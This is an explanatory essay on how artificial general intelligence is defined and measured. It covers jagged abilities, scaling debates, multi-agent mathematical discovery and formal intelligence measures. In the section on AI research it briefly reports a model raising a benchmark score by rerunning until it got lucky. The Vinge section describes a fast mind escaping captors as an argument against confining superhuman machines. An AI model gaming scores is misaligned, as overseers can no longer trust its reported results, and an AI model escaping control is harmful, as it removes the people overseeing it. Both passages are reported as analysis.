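In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. But when the research group Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.1, the model gave up on reproducing a training method that researchers had already published. Such systems are hard to classify as narrow or general. Narrow AI performs well on one task, such as playing chess, or on a small family of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has broad, roughly human-level ability. That description is loose, partly because people use "general" to mean at least three different things.

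### Where the terms come from

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that would rival the human brain "in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and do the work of a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation.

Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's use of the term. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book about machines with broad abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought it would be controversial, so he emailed friends for ideas. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he didn't love the name but found nothing better, and that someone pointed out Gubrud's earlier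 use a few years later.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, was already using "strong AI" for roughly the same idea and "narrow AI" for its opposite. Goertzel didn't want "strong AI" because it implied that existing programs were weak, even though Deep Blue was rather strong at chess. Searle had also given the phrase another meaning. Legg's term therefore replaced "strong AI", and Kurzweil's "narrow AI" remained as its opposite.

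The term "artificial general intelligence" was partly a complaint. Melanie Mitchell, interviewed for Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, says that some researchers thought projects like Deep Blue had drawn the field away from broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the term as an insult. She thinks it divided her colleagues into those doing meaningful work and everyone else, although some of the supposedly trivial work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped the whole field.

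### Searle's strong AI is a different idea

Searle's terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" name two views about computers, not two levels of ability. Weak AI is the view that a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind. Strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program "really is a mind". Goertzel paraphrases strong AI as the idea that if something behaves as if it has a mind, we should credit it with one. Searle's version differs slightly because it concerns programs. Someone who believes in strong AI can still deny that Block's conversation machine has a mind, on the grounds that a giant table is the wrong program.

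According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's own example was a narrow system, Schank's story program SAM, which could handle little beyond simple stories about familiar situations. Believers in strong AI could say that SAM understood those stories without thinking it could do anything else.

How general an AI is and whether it has a mind are separate questions. A frog can do few things and learn few new ones, but it presumably feels something. If strong AI is true, a program that reproduced the workings of a frog's brain would be a narrow AI with a mind. And if Searle is right, a program that did every job a person can do could still have no mind.

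Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that many people who say "AGI" mean superhuman ability, or are asking whether the system is conscious. He treats level of ability and generality as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good.

### Three things "general" can mean

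A system can be general in that it does many tasks, learns new tasks well, or combines its skills freely. People often have all three abilities, but machines and even small children can have one without the others. Toddlers can do few tasks, though they can learn a very wide range of them. The psychologist Alison Gopnik points out that young children learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly.

| Case | Range of tasks | Learning new tasks | Combining skills |
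| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess engine | One | None | None |
| AlphaFold | One, for a vast number of molecules | None without retraining | None |
| Language model alone | Very many, mostly with text | From examples in the conversation, which it then loses | Good within one answer |
| Language model with tools and memory | Wider, including software and long projects | As far as its notes carry over | Often very good, with odd lapses |
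| Average adult | Very many, including physical ones | Slow but lasting | Good |
| Expert | The same, with one very high peak | Fast near the speciality | Best within the speciality |

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is hard to classify as narrow or general because its one task is so large. It gives useful predictions for proteins that nobody has mapped, so it generalises well to new cases, but it can't learn a second task from a few examples. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in R&D World, says it is his favourite AI ever built because it is specialised.

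A chess engine is narrow in all three senses, but the method that produced it may be more general. DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same learning procedure for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and trained a separate network for each, so each resulting player was as narrow as Deep Blue.

A language model on its own can handle a very wide range of tasks, but its training stops before release. In *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*, Sharma reports that Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, describes such models as "frozen". Tools and memory change this a good deal. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the software around it kept its private reasoning between moves, so how well a system learns depends on more than its model.

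*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a recent example of combining skills. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. He could find no public instructions for this. The model read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the key colours and read the knob, and wrote six games suited to the limited hardware. He says they worked on the first try.

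The three senses explain some disagreements that seem to be about facts. Agüera y Arcas thinks that AGI arrived with the early language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, a veteran of the AGI research community, thinks that current systems don't deserve the "G", because an intelligent system would learn more from far less text. Both can be right, since Agüera y Arcas is judging the range of tasks and Bach is judging how well the system learns. Goertzel instead objects that Astra lacks a creative spark, and he has found nothing it does that he couldn't do himself, only more slowly.

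### Whether there is a line to cross

We can't find the line between narrow and general AI by counting tasks, because there is no agreed definition of a single task. Translating between 100 languages is one task, or 9,900 if each direction is counted separately. One American catalogue of work lists 232 activities, and a European one lists about 14,000 skills. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale in 2023 that separates narrow systems from general ones, but they didn't specify how many tasks a general system has to do.

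Some single tasks also require a lot of general ability. In a test usually credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. A machine built for one kitchen could make coffee with very little intelligence, but a machine in an unfamiliar kitchen has to find the cups, figure out the coffee maker, and cope if there is no milk.

Goertzel accepts that generality comes in degrees and that no real system will ever be totally general. That seems right, but the distinction between narrow and general systems is still useful. Everest is a mountain even though no exact height separates hills from mountains, and Deep Blue is narrow by any of the three standards. Systems that are high on one standard and low on another are harder to classify, and most of the systems people argue about are like that.

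### Superhuman and hopeless at once

A few months after AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a software engineer in Sri Lanka told several leading chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, in The Indian Express, reports the exchange and credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In 2023, Mollick and his co-authors had described a "jagged technological frontier", where a model does one task easily and fails at another that looks no harder.

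Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure how uneven a model's performance is across tasks. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how much people's scores vary. The result is how far above or below the human average the model scored, on a scale that can be compared across tasks. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across all the tasks, so a model that beat the human average by the same margin on this scale in every task would score zero.

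They illustrate the method with two of Google's models and two tests. The human average is 6.24 on the AIME, a 15-question American maths contest, and 64.2 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| Model | Maths contest | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 above | 1.02 below | 0.49 above | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 above | 0.47 above | 1.38 above | 0.91 |

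Gemini 2.5 Pro's average puts it modestly above people, which doesn't reflect its performance in either maths or puzzle solving. Gemini 3 Pro's results look more even, partly because the maths contest, the AIME, limits how high a model can score. It scored 14.25 out of 15, and even a perfect paper would be only 2.50 standard deviations above the human average. Once a model answers nearly every question correctly, its maths can improve without the index showing it. The two human groups also differ because students have to qualify for the AIME, so the maths figure compares the model with people who are already good at maths. Two tests are enough to illustrate the method, but they give little evidence of how uneven Gemini's abilities are.

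Morris and colleagues point out that people's abilities are uneven too, and that "jagged" means uneven in a way that differs from the human pattern. Their method makes the human pattern smooth by definition. If calculators were the standard, people would count as jagged, because they can discuss poetry but can't multiply two eight-digit numbers without paper.

The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* notes that in people, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, and that in AI it doesn't. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one set of mental tests tend to do well on others, though they dispute why. This pattern makes a single level a decent summary of a person. But it reflects how human abilities happen to be related, and nobody should expect it to hold for a machine that acquired its abilities in another way.

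Morris and colleagues suggest treating the level as a floor, the ability that a system has across all tasks, with peaks rising above it. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, similarly expects AGI to be jagged but with a floor that covers almost any intellectual task done on a computer. The floor is a better measure than the average because a high score on one task can't make up for a low score on another. But it depends entirely on which tasks are included. Robots succeed at only 12 percent of real household tasks, according to 2026 AI Index figures cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), so the floor is very low if housework counts.

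A model's average accuracy can mislead its users. A model that always succeeds on 19 of 20 equally common kinds of question and always fails on the other is right 95 percent of the time, but a user who can't recognise the kind it fails on has to check every answer. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats this as the central problem and concludes that a model's value depends on whether people can find where it is reliable.

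Nobody has fully explained the unevenness. Toner suggests in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that models peak in maths and code partly because a computer can check the answers, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts. Event planning has no such check. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) reports a small experiment using a task whose answer depends on five intermediate sums. A network that learned to give the answer also learned the sums, but unevenly, which explained some of its mistakes but not others. The researchers also distinguish between whether a sum can be read from inside the network, whether the network computes it exactly, and whether the network uses it in the answer. The same may be true of much larger models, but nobody has shown it.

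Some AI failures happen because the system doesn't notice its mistakes. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes the coding agent Claude Code repeatedly getting chess endgame positions wrong. It had already loaded chess software that could have checked them but didn't use it. A student who got a bad mark would try something else. Mollick had a milder version of this problem in November 2026, when he asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The research was sound, but the first version was a joyless website for a fifteen-week course, with tests, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. Each problem took minutes to fix once he complained, and he admits that he may not have said what he wanted. He calls the model "almost" AGI, by a definition that leaves out physical work and dealing with people.

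### LeCun and Hassabis

If people's abilities are uneven too, perhaps people aren't general either. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has said so for some time. In late 2025 he told a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves. He gave chess as an example, saying "we suck" at it because we can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

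Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that the human brain is approximately such a system. He also found it amazing that people invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

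LeCun's side replied at length in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote. The paper argues that people can handle only a sliver of all possible problems with the memory and attention they really have, and that they feel general because they can't see what they are missing. It treats what they could do with unlimited time and memory as irrelevant. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but the paper says he is good only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can beat him.

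Hassabis's argument from computability doesn't show that a brain can learn everything computable. Searle's man in the room can also carry out any program, given enough time. But learning everything computable would require finding the right programs from experience, which is much harder than carrying out programs that someone else supplies, and Turing's theory doesn't guarantee that a brain can do it.

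The chess example has its own weakness, because it concerns how well people do a task, not how many tasks they can learn. Carlsen loses to the engine, but he can also drive, cook and learn Portuguese. A better example for LeCun would be a useful task that people can't learn at all. The paper offers echolocation, which some animals do far better than people, although some blind people learn a rough version by clicking their tongues.

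Hassabis has a stronger case on invention, since people built the engines that beat them and no chess engine has built anything. LeCun's side can accept this, because they praise human adaptability in their paper and object mainly to calling it general. They want researchers to aim for systems that quickly learn important tasks, including ones people can't do, and to measure those systems by how fast they learn. This is the second of the three senses of "general", though they use another name for it. Much of the disagreement is over whether "general" should mean "as broad as people are" or "without limits", and no person has ever been general in the latter sense.

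### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to a mathematical result that people often use against the idea of AGI. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997. It covers methods that search for the best solution to a problem by trying one possibility after another. Averaged over all possible problems, any two such methods do equally well after the same number of tries, as long as neither tries the same possibility twice. Wolpert had already proved a similar result for learning from examples.

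A small case illustrates the learning version. Suppose a rule gives a yes or a no for every combination of three yes-or-no facts, such as whether a mushroom is red, spotted and tall. There are eight combinations, so there are 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, possible rules. A learner sees the right answer for seven combinations and has to guess the eighth. Exactly two of the 256 rules fit the seven answers, and they disagree about the eighth, so any guess is right under one rule and wrong under the other. Averaged over all 256 rules, any learner guesses the eighth answer correctly half the time, the same as a coin flip.

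A learner therefore cannot succeed without assuming something about the problems it will meet. A learner that expects simple patterns will do badly where there are none. No system can be best at every possible problem, so none could meet a definition of AGI that required this.

The theorem doesn't show that a general learner must be worse than a specialist at the problems we actually have. It gives every possible rule the same weight, and almost all of them have no pattern. With 20 yes-or-no facts there are 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> rules. Only about 2<sup>1000</sup> of them can be written in 1,000 bits. Nearly all the others need a description almost as long as a table with about a million entries, and nobody needs to learn them. A learner that assumed the world has some regularity could be good at physics, cookery and French, and would do worse only on patternless problems.

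The paper also makes an argument about resources. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over endlessly many tasks will have almost none left for each. This claim is separate from the theorem, and it assumes that tasks don't help one another, though sometimes they do. The paper grants that learning several tasks together can help when they share a structure and hurt when they compete. Its slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't fold our laundry. That sounds right for those two tasks, but the case for separate systems is less obvious when the tasks are writing a contract and summarising one.

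AlphaZero provides some evidence for each side. It used a learning method that wasn't specific to chess, yet it beat Stockfish, which people had spent years building for chess alone. The method's generality therefore didn't make it weaker at chess. But DeepMind still trained a separate network for each game.

### Breadth without understanding, and the reverse

Block's conversation machine would have breadth without understanding, but nobody can build it, so breadth remains decent evidence of understanding in real systems. That evidence is weaker when a system's abilities are uneven. We can usually trust a person who answers hard questions in nine areas of a subject to handle the tenth, but an uneven model has to be tested there too.

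Learning new tasks and combining skills are closer to grasp, because a large part of grasp is using an idea in an unfamiliar case. The games console on Mollick's keyboard is better evidence than another hundred exam questions would be, but it is evidence only about grasp. Goldfeder and colleagues mention that an AI could meet every standard and have no inner experience, but they set this possibility aside because they know of no test for it.

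Narrowness doesn't prove a lack of understanding either. A mechanic who understood only engines would still understand engines. Musser mentions people who lose the ability to speak or follow words after brain damage but can still do maths, play chess and compose music. They can do much less than before, but it would be strange to say they had stopped understanding chess.

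## Whether more speed and scale lead to general intelligence

Most people who expect artificial general intelligence soon expect it to come from more computing power. Developers can use that power to run a mind faster, run many copies of it, or train a better one. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used his example of the dog to discuss speed.

### A dog with a thousand years to think

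In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asks you to imagine that you are locked in your house and your captors think a million times more slowly than you do. Each minute for them would give you nearly two years to plan, so you would probably find a way out. Vinge was arguing against the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine a superhuman machine and safely use its results.

Vinge called a mind that is human in kind but much faster "weak superhumanity". He thought "strong superhumanity" would take more than a higher clock speed. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would "add up to any human insight", and clearly expected the answer to be no.

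At a million times normal speed, the thousand years would be over in less than nine hours. To the dog, a thrown stick would seem to stay in the air for about three weeks, so somebody would have to speed up its surroundings too, presumably by simulating them. Even then, the argument assumes that the dog is limited by the kind of mind it has, and that more experience wouldn't change that. This is plausible for dogs. Vinge thought it was true of people too, and wrote that any mind of fixed capacity would look like "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. He expected his fast human-like mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times normal speed, one week outside is about 19,000 years for the mind.

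The example of the fast dog is much less relevant to a mind whose capacity can grow. About sixty million years ago, our ancestors were small mammals with smaller brains than a dog's, and natural selection turned their descendants into people. Speeding up that process would have produced human insight sooner. A fast person could also do things a fast dog couldn't, such as keep notes, invent algebra or build a better computer. Vinge's own forecast depended on this kind of growth. He quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could design its own successor.

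Today's language models resemble the dog in one way, because their training stops before release. But they can write notes and programs, and their developers use them to help build the next model.

### What many minds can do in place of one

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he distinguished three forms it might take. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, describes them:

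- A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds. It improves when someone adds more of them or organises them better, and it suits jobs that split into parts.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

In Bostrom's terms, Vinge's dog gains speed but not quality. Bostrom thought that the three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at, but have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually create the others. Ten thousand competent engineers, or one engineer running ten thousand times faster, might design a better kind of mind. Dogs couldn't, in any number or at any speed, so the three forms have the same indirect reach only for minds that are already good enough to design better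 ones. Nobody knows exactly how good a mind must be to do that.

Adding more people is usually a poor substitute for faster thinking. A person who thought ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. Group members also have to spend time communicating, and some tasks can't be divided. A group does benefit from its members' different knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind could try different approaches one after another.

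Human science gives some idea of the returns to speed and scale, but readers of the summary disagreed about how to interpret it. One counted significant advances from 1800 to 2000 and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000, roughly as fast as the number of scientists rose. In that reader's view, adding scientists achieved almost nothing because nobody can read and use most of what they produce. Others replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. A researcher who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said the early experiments needed little more than a flake and a few wires, but a few years later a publishable one meant stacking several sheets with great precision. The counts fit both explanations. Machines that share what they learn more efficiently could do much better than we have if the problem is organisation, but they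 will face the same difficulty as we do if the problem is that discoveries get harder.

### Scaling laws and the bitter lesson

The argument from scale starts from what happens when developers train a larger model, and it doesn't depend on running the same mind faster or copying it.

During training, developers track a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. As they increased the size of the network, the amount of text and the compute together, the loss fell along a smooth curve known as a scaling law. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by roughly the same proportion. If that proportion is 10 percent, a thousand times more compute lowers the loss by 27 percent, and halving the loss takes nearly four million times more compute. The improvements are expensive but predictable, which is why companies were willing to pay for them. According to Second Thoughts'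 *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the start of 2022.

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but not what the model will be able to do at that loss. Supporters of scaling argue that a model trained to predict text better and better should acquire more and more abilities. Common word patterns are enough to guess much of a mathematics textbook, they say, but a model has to work a problem to predict its last line reliably. The network that predicted orbits without finding Newton's law shows that a system can sometimes predict well without finding the cause. However, ordinary text is far more varied than orbits and harder to predict with a single shortcut.

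*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that use more computation have always worked best in the end. Sutton argues that researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay the same, so they build in their own knowledge to compensate. This helps at first, but then computers get cheaper and simpler methods overtake theirs. In speech recognition, statistical programs outperformed those that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract in the 1970s. Computer vision moved from hand-designed edge detectors to networks that learn their own features, and chess and Go followed the same pattern. Chess fits the pattern less well than Sutton suggests, since grandmasters helped tune Deep Blue's scoring formula. Sutton thinks that search and learning can keep benefiting from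 more computation without limit.

Sutton's cases show general methods winning at particular tasks, not producing a general system. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the difference in *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, a written debate with the investor Michael Burry and others. In 2017, he says, most people bet on training agents from scratch at harder and harder tasks, including games such as StarCraft and Dota 2. The agents became superhuman at what they had trained on and useless at anything else. Broader ability came from training on huge amounts of varied text instead. More compute seems to have made each system better at whatever its training covered, so the breadth of the training mattered as much as its scale.

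### Has the curve faded?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that scaling won't fix the problems with language models. In an October 2025 lecture quoted by R&D World, he said that scaling laws are only "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", and that Moore's Law, the old trend in chip density, ran out. He pointed to Meta's Llama 4, which he said "fell off the curve", and to OpenAI's GPT-5, which he found "just okay" after three years of promises.

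Sutton wrote to Marcus to praise his criticism of language models, which delighted Marcus. R&D World treats this as a reversal, but the praise fits the end of Sutton's essay quite well, where he asks for agents that can "discover like we can" and warns against building in what people have already discovered. A model trained on human writing starts with an enormous number of those discoveries.

Many researchers shared these doubts. In a survey that accompanied a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76 percent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, as TechSpot reported. About 67 percent were academics and 19 percent worked in companies, according to van der Weij, and just over half were in North America, according to The Decoder. So the survey included few of the people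 running the largest experiments, who knew more about them but also had a financial interest in the answer.

Marcus is right that nothing guarantees the curves will continue, but his argument has done badly as a forecast that progress would stall. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel lists the advances in mathematics. Models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, could barely solve any high-school competition problems in 2024, won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and solved a famous open problem in September 2026.

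It is less clear that this was scaling in the original sense. Companies found new ways to use compute, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and letting a model reason for longer before it replies. When Patel interviewed Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in February 2026, he pointed out that nobody had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning (transcript in *Dario Amodei*). Amodei replied that he still held the hypothesis he had written up in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute". But his list of seven things that matter, summarised in Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, includes the amount of data, its quality, and the length of training as well as compute.

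Patel later paid for a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared training texts and network designs from 2019 to 2026. According to *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), better data improved next-token prediction more than better designs did. Researchers had mainly become better at filtering text and generating artificial examples.

This makes the AAAI question hard to score. Someone who answered "unlikely" in early 2025 could argue that reinforcement learning on this scale and teams of agents are no longer the approaches they were asked about, while someone who answered "likely" could argue that these are the same approaches with more compute.

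### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether the equations allowed a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so the equations would have broken down if they did. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for a solution to each.

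On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can happen, and a computer-checked version in Lean. In the solution, a swirl of fluid spirals inward, shrinking and speeding up, while a smooth outside force acts on it and its total energy stays finite.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. Each was a copy of an unreleased model that could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The group found the proof 88 hours after the first agents were launched. Multiplying the two figures gives 880,000 hours, or about 100 years, of agent time. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem during the run.

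Patel instead counts the 130 billion tokens the agents wrote, which he estimates would take one person 4,000 years of work. His figure is forty times larger mainly because he assumes that a person thinks at four or five tokens a second and works eight hours a day, while the agents averaged around 40 tokens a second and never stopped.

Noam Brown, who works on such systems at OpenAI, told Patel in *Noam Brown* (2026) that the 10,000 agents mostly saved time. Models do better the longer they think, but nobody wants to wait three years for a reply, so OpenAI spreads the thinking over many agents. Brown says this is less efficient, because no single agent has all the context. On his account, a collective was taking the place of a speed superintelligence.

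Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well because a computer can confirm a success. If 10,000 agents try different approaches and one succeeds, the failures cost only money. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Willison calculated that the tokens for all the problems OpenAI attempted in the same project would have cost about $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price.

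The agents also solved a related problem, about fluids without friction, and needed far less time for it.

| | Euler equations, no outside force | Navier–Stokes equations, smooth outside force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents working at once | Nearly 100 | About 10,000 |
| Time taken | About 50 hours | About 88 hours |
| Agent time | About 7 months | About 100 years |
| Role in the project | Convinced OpenAI to concentrate on Navier–Stokes | Main result |

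The Euler result seems to have depended a good deal on the model. OpenAI began the project because its new model, still in training, was performing much better than GPT-6 Astra on its tests, and it switched the agents to an improved version partway through. Ten thousand copies of a 2023 model that couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers would presumably have produced a lot of wrong mathematics. But OpenAI doesn't report what 10,000 copies of Astra would have done, or how far one copy of the new model would have got alone. Brown admits there isn't yet good science on groups of this size. Without those comparisons, nobody can say how much of the result came from the number of agents and how much from the quality of each one.

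People contributed a lot too. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the question to different groups of agents, used the Euler solution as a prompt, and shared the most useful ideas from each group with the others. Much of the mathematical strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. They had built solutions from an infinite series of layers, each well behaved, that together reach infinite speed. The outside force in their solutions was too rough to satisfy the terms of the prize, and the remaining step was to make it smooth.

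Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used the same strategy with several AI models to solve a version of the Euler problem with an outside force. OpenAI started its run after hearing rumours of their work. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before publication, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

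### Tasks a computer can check

Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI that won gold at the olympiad would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson said winning gold would be one more benchmark, and Patel says in *Grant Sanderson* that he now thinks Sanderson was right. Patel says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos.

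He nevertheless announced on 13 November 2026 that he had shortened his forecast for superintelligence, largely because of what had happened in mathematics. He doesn't claim that being good at proofs makes a system good at everything else. His argument goes through AI research:

1. AI systems improve very quickly at well-defined problems whose answers a computer can check.
2. Much of AI research consists of such problems, since a new training method either lowers the loss or doesn't.
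3. So AI systems will soon be as good as the best human researchers at improving AI.
4. Better AI methods tend to help with everything, so broad ability will follow.

The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that mathematics is more than proof, and that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research, where companies want better models and don't need new theories. His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining ideas that were already in print. For the fourth step, Patel points to how each generation of models has improved. GPT-6 is still narrow compared with a person, but it is better than GPT-3 at almost everything.

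Patel also cites evidence that the process has begun. The evaluation group METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) would question the term "well-scoped." In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published three days before Patel's essay, they see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they say most tests of that automation use tasks where success is easy to verify. When they gave agents open-ended research projects, expert reviewers rejected the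 papers.

So the dispute is mostly about Patel's second step. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, argued that the hard part of AI research is turning a vague goal into a score that a system can't cheat. Epoch's experiment supports her, because Claude Fable 5 had a clear score to improve and raised it by repeating runs until it got lucky. Patel answers that there are plenty of good measures, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. GPT-6 Astra has already done well on a simple version of the video-game test, but nobody has come close to passing the general relativity test.

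Some good ideas fail every available test when they are new. In *Terence Tao*, Patel raised this himself when he introduced his interview with the mathematician. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits, but his circular orbits predicted their positions less accurately than the old Earth-centred system. A researcher rewarded for accurate predictions would have kept the Earth at the centre until Kepler introduced elliptical orbits more than half a century later.

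## Definitions of general intelligence and how each is measured

Patel's forecast depends on finding good ways to score AI research. Anyone who says that a system has reached general intelligence also needs a score, and the best-known definitions measure different things: the reward an agent earns, the practice it needs, the paid work it could do, its rank among skilled adults, or its results on tests like those psychologists give people.

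### Reward in every environment a computer could simulate

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condensed many experts' definitions of intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Shane Legg had earlier given AGI its name, and Marcus Hutter had worked out mathematically how a perfect learning machine with unlimited computing power would behave. They wanted a definition that would fit a person, a dog, a fly or a chatbot, so they left out anything specific to human senses or culture.

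Legg and Hutter define an agent as anything that takes in signals and chooses actions. An environment returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, puzzle or test fits this pattern.

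Their formula adds up how well the agent does in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

- π is the agent. Its next action may depend on everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, including random ones such as the coin game.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments that pay out at most 1 in total, so V lies between 0 and 1.
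- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

Simple environments count for more in Legg and Hutter's measure because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Nearly everyone would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then 58 for k = 5. 58 would be the wrong answer on an IQ test, and an agent that expected such patterns would earn little reward in simple environments.

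Suppose there were only two environments. In the first, the agent presses one of two buttons and earns a reward whenever it switches buttons. In the second, it plays chess. If the button game took 5 bits to describe and chess took 12, although the real lengths would be much greater, their weights would be 1/32 and 1/4,096. A chess specialist that always presses the same button earns 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second, so it scores 1/4,096, or about 0.0002. A simple learner that loses every game of chess but soon learns to switch buttons might earn 0.9 in the first environment. It would then score 0.9/32, or about 0.028, which is 115 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise give Deep Blue a very low score, below that of a program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

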